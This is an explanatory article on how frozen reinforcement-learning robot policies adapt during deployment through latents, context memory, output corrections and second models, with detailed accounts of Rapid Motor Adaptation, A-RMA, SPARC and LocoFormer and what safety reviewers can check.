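# Adapting a deployed reinforcement-learning policy without gradient updates: what can change while it runs, and the safety risks

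## What a frozen policy is and what can still change when it runs

A control policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In robots that learn to walk, reach or carry, this function is usually a neural network, and what it computes depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights once training ends, so the robot runs a frozen policy, meaning one whose weights stay the same throughout deployment.

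A frozen policy's behaviour can still change, because the robot's movements may also depend on other numbers, inside or around the network, that change during use. One example is a running estimate of how heavy the robot is. These changes can keep a robot upright when conditions shift, but nobody tests the new behaviour before the robot acts on it. It therefore matters what an operator or a regulator can still rely on, and which of them can check.

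### A walking robot with a load

Suppose someone straps a 5 kg pack to the back of a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, similar to the one trained to walk in *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021). Many times a second, the robot's policy receives an observation of its joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt, and returns an action. In this example, the action is a target position for each joint, which a simpler controller turns into motor torque.

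Computing the action takes one forward pass, which runs the calculation from input to output with the current weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that changing the weights usually takes a backward pass as well. The backward pass calculates how the loss, a measure of how badly the network did, would change with each weight. A gradient update then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

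Reinforcement learning makes such updates by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome (for example, adding points for moving forward and subtracting them for jerky motion), and the updates make better-scoring actions more likely. Learning to walk this way takes a great many attempts, many of which end in a fall, so developers usually run them in simulation.

A simulator never quite matches the real machine. Developers commonly compensate with domain randomization, varying the simulated physics so that one policy has to cope with the whole range. To train *BFM-Zero*, a controller for humanoid robots, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) vary the masses of the robot's parts, friction, joint offsets and the torso's centre of mass, and add pushes and sensor noise. However, a policy that must handle every load in the range may walk too cautiously under most of them. The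 method is also limited because developers have to list the sources of variation beforehand and model them well enough to simulate, as Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*.

The pack on the robot's back causes a dynamics shift, a difference between the physics in training and the physics in use. The same joint command lifts the body less than it did on the nominal robot, the unloaded machine that was tested and approved. If training covered payloads up to 6 kg, a 5 kg pack is within that range and a 9 kg pack is out of distribution. A policy that ignored the difference would send commands suited to the unloaded robot.

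### Five things that can change

The action of the deployed robot at time t can be written as

aₜ = π(oₜ, zₜ, Cₜ; θ) + δₜ

Here π is the policy, θ is its weights, and oₜ is the current observation. The latent zₜ is a short vector that encodes the conditions or the task. The context Cₜ is a record of recent observations, actions and sometimes rewards, and δₜ is a correction that another component adds to the network's output. Few robots use all of these terms. Freezing the policy fixes θ, but oₜ, zₜ, Cₜ and δₜ can still change as it runs.

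Any robot's observations vary, and responding to them is ordinary feedback, as in a thermostat. Adaptation means that the robot's response to the same observation changes. If the robot is in exactly the same posture before and after the pack goes on, oₜ is identical both times. If the action still differs, and the policy has no deliberate randomness, the difference has to come from zₜ, Cₜ or δₜ, or from a second model between the network and the motors. The runtime state is the set of numbers that produces this difference.

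**An estimated latent.** A small second network can compute the latent zₜ from a short stretch of the robot's own recent motion. The pack makes each leg move a little less than commanded, and the size of the shortfall gives information about the load. When the latent changes, so does the policy's response to a given posture. Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method of Kumar and colleagues, works this way. Both networks run only forward passes, and the second keeps updating the latent for as long as the robot walks.

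**The context.** A policy can also take the record itself as input, with no separate summary. Moeini and colleagues describe policies whose performance improves as the record of a task grows, while θ stays fixed, and call this in-context reinforcement learning. The usual explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that the forward pass has come to implement a learning algorithm. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which concerns language models, states that the resulting policy "thus changes with t even though θ is fixed". In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) train a policy for walking robots. Its memory persists from one attempt to the next, so a fall is still in the record when the robot starts again. The context can also come from outside the robot's own experience. The system in *StellaVLA* (2026) retrieves an earlier demonstration and converts it into a structured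 plan of subtasks and motions. In a system like that, whoever maintains the store of demonstrations influences what the robot does.

The latent in BFM-Zero encodes a task, such as a pose to reach, and if the first latent performs poorly, a search can look for a better one. For single poses, Li and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of candidate latents, runs the policy with each, keeps the ones that score best, draws the next batch around those, and repeats. The search doesn't change any network. Because it runs in a simulator, a person could, at least briefly, inspect the new latent before the physical robot moves. Other projects have searched with trials on the real robot, which removes this chance to inspect a latent before the robot acts on it.

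A separate component can compensate for a load by correcting the policy's output, even if the policy has no information about the load. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds a controller that contains equations for the nominal robot. The controller predicts how the robot should move, treats any difference from the measured motion as a disturbance, and adds a command to cancel as much of it as the motors can. The correction changes while the robot runs, but the rule that computes it stays fixed. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the policy's plan unchanged and corrects the commands that carry it out.

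**A second model** changes how the system chooses an action, so it does not fit the sum above. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) multiply a frozen policy's probability for each possible action by the output of a second network, which depends on a goal supplied at deployment. An exponent on each factor sets how much it counts. Changing the goal changes the product without changing either network's weights. A second model can also act as a verifier, picking one of several plans that the frozen policy proposes.

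A single robot may combine several of these. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, instead classify test-time adaptation by where recent experience is stored: in a latent, in the context, or in temporary weights that the system sets by gradient descent during use and later discards. They don't distinguish an estimated latent from a searched one, and they have no separate category for corrections or second models. Those distinctions are useful to someone who has to check the robot. A correction is a visible quantity in the same units as the command, so it can be logged and capped, whereas the effect of a latent shows only after it has passed through the network.

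### The boundary with gradient-based adaptation

In the literature, "test-time adaptation" covers any change in a deployed system driven by the data it encounters in use. Much of that work does change the weights. The three methods below do so without human labels while they run, which makes them easy to confuse with the mechanisms above.

TARL, described in *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), takes gradient steps that lower the entropy of a policy's action choices. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it favours one. Lowering it is meant to steer the policy away from actions its training data did not cover. A penalty keeps the updated policy close to the original. The policy is not frozen under TARL, because the method changes a small share of its weights, those in the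 layer-normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

TEMPO, the method of Alfarra and colleagues, relies on a critic, a second network that training produces alongside the policy and that estimates how well an action will turn out in the long run. The robot keeps a small memory of recent observations, favouring those the critic rates as bad. At intervals the method takes a gradient step on the policy's weights,

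θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size and the loss L falls as the critic's estimate rises. A further term in L rewards spread in the critic's predictions, so that the policy does not chase estimates the critic is overconfident about. There is a frozen network in this system, but it is the critic.

The third method, TT-VLA, applies to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motion. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model estimates how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward at each step is the change in that estimate. A simplified form of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then updates the policy's weights during the episode.

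SCOUT is harder to place. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, give a robot arm two networks that share a latent q, which encodes a belief about hidden physics such as where the weight sits in an uneven bar. One network chooses the action and the other predicts its outcome. After each attempt the system computes the squared error L(q) between predicted and actual outcome and adjusts the latent:

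q ← q − α∇L(q)

SCOUT keeps every network weight frozen, but the robot still runs gradient descent on a handful of input numbers while deployed. SCOUT therefore belongs with the estimated latents if the test is frozen weights, but not if the test is the absence of gradient updates. The first test matters more for a reviewer, because comparing the weight file before and after use would show no difference, just as with a latent that a forward pass computes.

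Developers also use gradient updates to train most of the adapters that run without them. The network that estimates a latent is trained by gradient updates in simulation, and a policy learns to use context in the same way. Even RoboAda, which fits its corrections in closed form, learns its starting assumptions by backpropagation. The rule that Cheng and colleagues use is an exception, since engineers derive it from equations. Because an adapter is finished before deployment, reviewers can test it then, but they cannot examine every state it will later produce.

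### What offline review checks

Offline review means testing and approving a behaviour before the system is allowed to use it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for learned controllers. Engineers derive requirements for the learned part from the whole system's safety requirements and a description of where it will operate. In the worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle, one requirement allows no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes the verification plan. The trained model then undergoes verification, followed by integration tests in realistic scenarios. If it fails a requirement, the process may return to an earlier stage.

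Someone then decides whether to release the policy. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this decision at the driverless-taxi company Waymo as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. Waymo (2025) bases it on twelve criteria. New operating areas, new vehicle platforms and major software upgrades trigger the process, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*. These events are all planned, but a robot's load can change without planning, for example when someone puts a pack on its back, and the policy's latent then changes without a software upgrade.

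A version number identifies θ and the code around it. Two robots with the same number count as the same product, but one that has carried packs all morning may respond to a given posture differently from one just out of its box. Predicting either robot's action requires both its version number and its runtime state, and the state after a morning's work did not exist when reviewers approved the version.

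The whole system, including the adapter, is still a fixed function from the robot's entire history to its next action. Reviewers can test that function, for example by loading the robot with 1, 3 and 6 kg and checking whether it walks, but they can't test every case. A latent of eight numbers, the size used in Rapid Motor Adaptation, has a hundred million settings if each number takes only ten values, and a context holding several seconds of motion has far more. Reviewers can therefore test only a sample, and the value of the results depends on how closely that sample resembles the states that will arise in use.

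Freezing the weights can hide a change in a robot's behaviour. Hossain and colleagues note that a policy may have to stay frozen because any change to it "requires governance or revalidation". Steering it with a second model changes what the robot does but leaves the approved network intact. The approval still holds if it covered only the network, but if it was meant to vouch for the robot's behaviour, the combined system needs its own review.

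*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which concerns AI systems in general, makes a separate claim that the error rate will not drift past a set limit during deployment. It supports this claim with continued training, which a frozen policy does not receive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a snapshot taken before deployment is poorly suited to systems that change. It proposes tying each safety claim to the assumptions under which its evidence holds, and letting evidence from use strengthen or overturn the claim. For the walking robot, one such assumption might be that the payload is below 6 kg. If the robot has no load sensor, the latent may be the closest thing it has to a measurement of the payload, and a check based on the latent would be subject to the latent's errors.

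## Rapid Motor Adaptation: a legged robot that estimates its conditions from its own motion

If a robot's latent has to replace a load sensor, a reviewer needs to know how the robot computes it and how inaccurate it can be. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), published by Kumar and colleagues in 2021, is the usual reference point, and papers from 2026 still adopt its design or use it as a baseline. The original experiments used Unitree's A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot. It walked without a camera, using only joint sensors, a tilt sensor and contact sensors in its feet.

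RMA's second network, the adaptation module, infers the latent's eight numbers from the gap between commanded and actual movement over half a second.

### Two phases of training

In a simulator, the developers know every physical setting. Kumar and colleagues put 17 of them into a vector e: three numbers for the added mass and where it sits, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. A small network μ, the encoder, compresses these into the latent. The base policy π then computes the action from the robot's state x (30 numbers), the previous action and the latent:

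zₜ = μ(eₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever information about the conditions helps the policy earn reward. The training doesn't require any of the encoder's eight output numbers to equal a mass or a friction coefficient.

The reward grows with forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second, with penalties for sideways movement, wasted energy, hard footfalls and jerky torques. Kumar and colleagues start these penalties very small and raise them gradually, because the simulated robot learns to stay where it is if the full penalties apply from the beginning. This phase takes 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

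The training ranges limit what the encoder can represent. Payload runs from 0 to 6 kg, friction from 0.05 to 4.5 (rubber on concrete is about 1) and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. The simulator has a 0.4% chance of drawing new settings at each time step, so conditions change mid-walk about once every 250 steps, or every 2.5 seconds at the policy's rate of 100 actions per second.

Nobody can supply e on a real robot. The second phase therefore trains the adaptation module φ to predict the latent from the last 50 states and actions, which cover 0.5 seconds:

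ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

The simulator can still compute the true latent z, so the module trains by supervised learning, with the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖² as its loss.

Kumar and colleagues let the module's own predictions drive the policy in simulation from the start, when the module is still random. The robot stumbles, the simulator supplies the correct latent for each stumble, and the module trains on the stumbles paired with their correct latents. They repeat this with the improved module until it stops improving, which takes about three hours. If the robot walked with the true latent instead, the data would show almost only good walking, and the module would have no examples of a robot about to fall.

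On the real robot, the module produces a new latent about ten times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second using the most recent latent. The two run without a shared clock. They are separate partly because the robot's computer is small. A single policy that read the whole record directly could run only ten times a second on that computer, and it also walked worse in simulation.

### A 5 kg load in mid-walk

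In one trial, the experimenters throw a 5 kg sandbag onto the A1's back while it is walking. The body dips when the bag lands, but for up to a tenth of a second the policy still uses the old latent, which reflects an unloaded robot. During that time, it responds only through ordinary feedback, to the changed joint angles and tilt.

When the first new latent arrives, at most a fifth of the half-second record comes from walking with the load. The older, unloaded walking takes a full half second to drop out of the record, so half a second is a rough lower limit on how soon the estimate can settle. Kumar and colleagues say the whole adaptation takes less than a second.

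During that time the two plotted latent components, the second and the seventh, jump to new values. The knee torque settles at a higher level than before, the body rises again, and the rhythm of the steps returns roughly to what it was. The latent does not return to its old value because the bag is still there.

In another trial, the robot crosses an oily plastic sheet with its feet wrapped in plastic. The plot for that trial shows the first and fifth components, which shift when the robot begins to slip. Kumar and colleagues don't assign a physical quantity to any of the eight components.

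### Results on the robot and in simulation

Kumar and colleagues ran five indoor trials per task, or two where a method failed so badly that more might have damaged the robot. With the module, the A1 crossed foam and a mattress every time and got down a 15 cm step in 80% of trials. It crossed the oily sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg with what they call a high success rate. That is the robot's own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. With the module switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward.

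Outdoors, the robot had no failures on sand, mud, dirt or tall vegetation. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the steps of a hiking trail and in 80% across piles of cement and pebbles, although it had not trained on stairs or sinking ground. Kumar and colleagues report these results as percentages, without the number of trials. Five trials are also few for a safety argument, because a robot with a true success rate of only 55% would succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

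The simulation results come from far more data, with 1,000 episodes for each of three separately trained policies. The test ranges were slightly wider than in training (payload up to 7 kg, friction from 0.04 to 6.0), and conditions changed more often. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. The same policy succeeded in 76.2% when given the true latent, so estimation error accounted for only a small part of the failures.

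Without the adaptation module, the success rate fell to 52.1%, below the 62.4% achieved by a policy trained to cope with all conditions without a latent. Once a policy has learned to depend on a latent, removing the estimate leaves the robot worse off than if its policy had been trained without one. An operator who suspects the module is faulty therefore cannot assume that switching it off is safe.

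### What a reviewer can read from the latent

Kumar and colleagues compare the module to a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. RMA's module outputs an estimate of eight numbers but, unlike a Kalman filter, doesn't compute how uncertain that estimate is.

The training loss shows what this leaves out. Write h for the half-second record and E[z|h] for the average of all the true latents that could have produced it. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

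E‖φ(h) − z‖² = E‖φ(h) − E[z|h]‖² + E‖z − E[z|h]‖²

Training on the record of the robot's motion can shrink the first part but not the second, which is the spread among conditions that look the same in that record. Even a perfectly trained module outputs only an average, and neither the policy nor a log file receives the size of the spread. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the same limit for a student policy that imitates a teacher with extra information. The student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions.

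Averaging is often harmless. Suppose a heavy pack and weak motors make the legs fall short by the same amount. If both conditions need the same response, the encoder can give them the same latent, and Kumar and colleagues argue that the compression to eight numbers handles some of these cases. But if two conditions produce the same half second of motion and need different responses, the average may suit neither, and the resulting latent could still look normal.

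The module has also learned only from simulated variation, yet it returns eight numbers for any record, including one from a condition the simulator never produced. The 12 kg trials show that the result can still be useful well outside the training range, but they don't establish when it stops being useful. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) argues that reconstructing a latent from history is prone to overfitting when real dynamics are far from those in training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, argue that such encoders struggle to recover the underlying physics under severe disturbances. Both papers propose rival methods, so their criticism deserves some caution, though it is consistent with how the module learns.

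A reviewer cannot check the latent directly against the real load. Kumar and colleagues say that the latent need not be correct in any "ground truth" sense, as long as it leads to the right action. Even a reviewer who knows that the pack weighs 5 kg has no way to measure what the latent's seventh component should be. The reviewer can compare the latent with the one the encoder would produce for a 5 kg load in simulation, but that only tests whether it agrees with the simulator.

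Probing partly gets around this. Researchers freeze a network and fit a linear formula that predicts a physical quantity from its internal values. *SleepWalking* (2026) applies probes to the hidden layers of walking policies. On a four-legged robot, a probe of the second hidden layer recovered the direction of gravity relative to the body with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. For the true position of a step edge, the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The method can therefore recover some quantities after the fact, but someone has to check each one separately.

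In *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a policy depends on its estimate. Their simulated robot runs towards a goal past obstacles, and a learned safety network hands control to a recovery policy when a collision looks likely. When they replaced the latent in an RMA-based version with random numbers from the same distribution, the collision rate rose from 12.51% to 19.37%. Their own system, BAS, estimates payload mass, friction and the shift in the centre of mass as readable physical values. Replacing these estimates in the same way raised the collision rate from 1.11% to 100%.

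Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the RMA policy is more conservative and adapts less. Whether the latent was right or wrong had a limited effect on that system's performance. BAS performed far better with working estimates but failed completely without them, so a readable estimate can be the part that most needs protection. Zhong and colleagues also warn that the readable estimates on the real robot may differ from the true values, especially for friction, and they rely mainly on the trends.

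On hardware, BAS completed 26 of 32 safety trials, while an RMA variant completed 13 of 32. That variant used a different safety training method, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the readable estimates.

### A-RMA: retraining the policy on imperfect estimates

Estimation error reduced performance only slightly on the four-legged A1, but much more on a two-legged robot. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on Cassie, which is life-sized. The encoder compressed 147 environment parameters to eight numbers, and the module estimated those numbers from about two seconds of motion. The module's error remained too high throughout training, so the base policy, which had trained on the exact numbers, performed much worse when it received estimates.

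A-RMA adds a third training phase in simulation. This phase freezes the adaptation module and resumes reinforcement learning on the base policy, which now receives the module's imperfect estimates. The policy thus learns to walk despite the errors the module typically makes. Both networks are then frozen for deployment, as in RMA.

In simulated episodes of at most 20 seconds, the average time before a fall rose from 11.4 seconds with RMA to 14.0 with A-RMA. A policy given the true conditions lasted 14.2 seconds, so A-RMA's extra phase closed nearly all of that gap. Joint jerk fell from 0.92 to 0.30, while the error in following speed commands stayed about the same. When the researchers computed the latent once at the start and held it fixed, the robot lasted only 7.1 seconds, which suggests that continual updating matters a lot. Each average comes from ten episodes.

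RMA and A-RMA both kept the robot stable on slippery floors down to the same friction coefficient, 0.2, but the robot drifted sideways much less with A-RMA.

The real Cassie towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg, crossed wet plastic sheeting and walked over foam and planks. The researchers ran the towing and rough-ground tests twice. They report no hardware trials of plain RMA, so the measured gain over RMA comes from simulation.

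A-RMA reduces the consequences of estimation error but does not change the estimator. The robot still has no signal that an estimate is wrong, and the policy has learned to tolerate only the errors that arise in simulation. A policy can also easily become tolerant of a bad input by responding to it less. Mehta, Mishra and colleagues (2026) identify this risk in *Feeling Through the Load*, which describes a four-legged robot that carries a loose load and yields when a person pushes the load.

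Their policy uses an RMA-style latent and a separate estimate of the pushing force. During the final retraining, they penalized the policy for deviating from a frozen copy trained with the true force. In simulation, the robot then moved 83% of the intended distance when pushed, compared with 86% for a policy given the true force. Their estimator also outputs the probability that someone is pushing the robot, which is a limited form of the confidence measure that RMA lacks.

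The real robot still strayed from a straight path by 4.5 cm on average, compared with 2.5 cm for a baseline without a force estimate. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the estimator was reacting to the load shifting and that the policy was making unwanted corrections.

### Successors up to 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPARC, a method that merges RMA's two phases into one. An expert policy trains with access to the true conditions while an adapter learns to predict the expert's latent from history. The adapter's target changes as the expert improves, but developers no longer have to choose one finished expert for it to copy. As in RMA's second phase, the policy that will run without the true conditions also controls the agent during training.

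They tested SPARC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their physical properties were, trained on the most typical 80%, and held back the remaining 100 or so. The figures below give the percentage of these unseen cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Track | Current observation only | RMA | SPARC | True car properties supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
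| Grand Valley | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Nürburgring | 81.9 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |

SPARC's clearest gain over RMA is on the Nürburgring, a long and difficult track where RMA did worse than a policy that could adapt only through ordinary feedback. Grooten and colleagues suggest that an adapter trained against a single finished expert can overfit. The last column also gives a reason for caution when checking a latent against the truth. On two tracks, a policy that received the correct properties of each unfamiliar car, but no history, failed to finish more often than policies that received neither.

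Grooten and colleagues also trained with one car's mass and engine power varied between 75% and 125% of normal, then tested between 50% and 150%. SPARC finished laps in 99.9% of the settings outside the training range, and RMA in 99.2%. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and they leave trials on physical robots to future work.

Work on real robots has partly moved towards estimates that people can read. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) sorts methods based on RMA by whether they infer a latent or an explicit physical quantity. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) describe an explicit module that estimates the mass of the trunk and the usable range of each joint. Its estimates settle within about 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. They also built a latent version, and in simulation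 both versions performed nearly as well as a policy given the true values. In the 2021 RMA experiments, by contrast, a version that predicted the physical parameters directly succeeded in only 56.5% of episodes.

For the hardware trials, Li, Ai and colleagues chose the explicit version because people can inspect its estimates while the robot walks. They ran ten trials per condition on a Unitree Go2, which weighs 15.7 kg. With a 2.5 kg load, adaptation raised the success rate from 30% to 70%. With a 5 kg load, the rate rose from zero to only 50%, even though the training range extended to 7 kg. With one front leg restricted to 30% of its normal range, the rate rose from 20% to 80%.

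In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the policy a different kind of readable signal. They argue that latent modules lack an explicit physical signal for detecting abrupt changes. CARO uses the equations of motion for a robot with a fixed trunk to calculate the joint torques the observed movement would require, then subtracts the torques the controller commanded. The policy receives an estimate of this difference as an input. They prove that the estimation error stays within a limit as long as the difference doesn't change too quickly between samples, but the proof doesn't cover how the policy uses the estimate.

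Researchers have also used RMA as a baseline for robot arms. In *TAM*, Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026) had a real arm push boxes in 21 trials per method. The unadapted policy succeeded in 10 trials, an RMA version in 11, and their own module, which corrects the motor torques without changing the policy, in 16. RoboAda, discussed in a later section, also includes an RMA-style method in its comparisons. LocoFormer, the walking policy of Liu and colleagues, has no separate estimate and relies on a much longer memory instead.

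Dai and colleagues do change the policy's weights, but between deployments. They record a two-legged robot walking under the new conditions, train a model of its dynamics on the recordings, and retrain the policy inside that model. Their tests include an oiled floor and a load equal to 80% of the robot's weight. This produces a new fixed policy that people can test before running it on the robot, but the method cannot respond to a sudden change, such as a sandbag landing on the robot mid-stride.

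## LocoFormer: a walking policy that adapts through its memory of earlier attempts

RMA's adaptation module reads the last half second of motion. That is long enough to detect a sandbag landing on the robot, but a fall drops out of the record before the robot takes its next step. LocoFormer, which Liu and colleagues at the robotics company Skild AI presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2025, keeps a much longer record. Its only runtime state is its context, which holds many seconds of motion and can include earlier falls.

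### Training on generated robots

Kumar and colleagues trained RMA for one model of robot. Liu and colleagues instead wrote a program that generates random bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled versions of both. The program varies the order of the joints, the masses, the control gains and the joint limits over much wider ranges than usual. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) gives the number of robots as 100,000. The training set contains no commercial robots, so every real machine is new to the policy.

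To control robots with different motors, the policy uses one fixed list of joints, long enough to cover most current legged robots. It outputs a target position for every joint on the list, and each robot uses the entries that match its own motors. The policy receives no description of the body, so it can adapt only by observing how the body responds to commands. Liu and colleagues argue that a few hundred milliseconds of motion contain too little information to adapt this way across such varied bodies.

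Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, although the cost per generated robot was far lower.

### Why learning from a fall pays

An attempt, in what follows, is one run from a starting posture to a fall or a time limit. Reinforcement learning for walking usually scores each attempt separately, so the policy gains nothing later from a fall. LocoFormer's training groups k attempts with the same body into a series and carries the memory over from one to the next. The objective is the expected total reward for the series:

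J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first sum runs over the attempts and the second over the time steps in each. Hᵢ₋₁ is the total number of steps in all attempts before the i-th, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose one policy shuffles timidly and earns only 2 points in each of three attempts, for a total of 6. Another moves boldly, falls and earns nothing in its first attempt, but with that fall in its memory it walks properly and earns 5 points in each of the other two. Ignoring the discount, its total is 10, so training favours it. If its memory were blank at the start of every attempt, the bold policy would fall all three times and score zero.

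The discount factor γ limits how far ahead this incentive extends. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away would keep less than 1% of its value with a γ of 0.99, and about 61% with a γ of 0.999.

In the large training runs, Liu and colleagues replace the fixed number of attempts with a randomly chosen time budget. The simulated robot can fall and restart as often as the budget allows before a final attempt. Training begins with short attempts and budgets, then lengthens both.

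The objective comes from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which calls a single run an episode and a series of runs a trial. *LocoFormer* uses the two terms the other way round.

RL² uses a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives the observation, the last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The hidden state carries over between attempts but resets when the task changes. Gradient updates change the weights slowly, over many series of attempts, while the hidden state changes quickly within each series. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximizing reward over several attempts requires a policy to explore quickly, because the later attempts benefit.

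Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes whose layout and target stayed fixed for two attempts. The average length of successful paths fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second. Occasionally the agent found the target and then searched for it again from scratch. When they allowed five attempts instead of the two used in training, the average rose to about 43 steps and stayed there.

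The hidden state may carry something simpler than a learning algorithm between attempts. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) compares an RL² agent with an agent that could not implement such an algorithm. Both tried a random option first and then chose the best one, and their final scores were similar. The paper concludes that the hidden state holds a belief about which task the agent is facing.

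Measurements inside LocoFormer fit that account. Liu and colleagues ran four humanoid variants in simulation and averaged the output of the network's second layer. The outputs looked alike during the first second but had separated into clusters by five seconds. If the policy mainly identifies which familiar kind of body it is controlling, the main concern is a body unlike any in training.

LocoFormer's policy reads states and actions but, unlike an RL² policy, not rewards, so nothing has to score a real robot's performance while it walks. This also removes one input that an attacker could corrupt. A later section shows how much damage corrupted rewards can do to policies that read them.

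### How far back the memory reaches

LocoFormer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A standard transformer compares every time step in its input with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of time steps. A walking robot adds 50 time steps a second and needs each action almost immediately.

Liu and colleagues therefore use a variant called Transformer-XL, which divides the record into segments of L steps. While processing one segment, each layer also reads stored values from the segment before it. Those values already contain information from the segment before that, which the layer below had read. Each of the N layers thus extends the reach by one segment:

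reach = (N + 1) × L = (6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps

At 50 steps a second, 896 steps take 17.9 seconds, about 36 times as long as the record RMA keeps. Information could travel through the network from at most that far back, and some of it may be lost along the way.

During deployment, the robot stores values for only the latest 2L − 1 = 255 steps, or 5.1 seconds. Older steps affect the action only through their influence on these stored values. Because the stored window moves forward one step at a time, information can travel up to 254 steps per layer, so the real robot's actions can depend on inputs from closer to 30 seconds ago than 18. An investigator who wants to reproduce an action exactly would need a log covering at least that period.

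During half a minute of steady walking, new steps push all record of a fall out of the memory. The newer record still shows how the legs respond to commands, so the robot may well continue to walk properly. Half a minute of standing still, however, replaces the useful record with one that contains almost nothing about walking. A robot that then sets off has an almost blank memory and may fall again for the same reason. Switching the robot off has the same effect unless someone saves the record and reloads it. Liu and colleagues report no tests of walking after a long standstill or a restart.

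### Results in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated versions of ten real robots: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two wheeled robots. None of them appeared in training. Each robot was tested on rough ground in 1,000 randomized environments. The score is the distance the robot covered towards a random goal, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average, ten robots | TRON1 (biped) | A1 (quadruped) | Go2-W (wheeled) |
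|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, blank memory | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Transformer given the body's layout, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The first two rows show that most of the adaptation happens within the attempt itself. Five seconds of earlier experience adds only 0.02 on average. The gain is largest on TRON1, which has no ankle joints. In one simulated example, TRON1 fell in its early attempts and walked by the fourth.

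The recurrent baseline uses the same family of networks as RL². Its score of 0.37 indicates that training across attempts is not enough on its own and that the form of the memory matters a lot. In the fourth row, the policy received an accurate description of the robot's body but could look back only 64 steps, or about 1.3 seconds. It nearly matched the specialist on the A1 but failed almost completely on TRON1. This resembles a result from SPARC's racing cars, where correct information about an unfamiliar car did not make up for a missing history.

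A score of 0.96 could come from nearly all the robots reaching the goal while a few fall immediately, or from many stopping slightly short. The score is therefore not a success rate, and it doesn't distinguish between these two cases, which would pose very different risks to someone standing next to the robot.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of physical variation and measured how long generated robots stayed upright in six-second runs. All four kinds of robot stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand.

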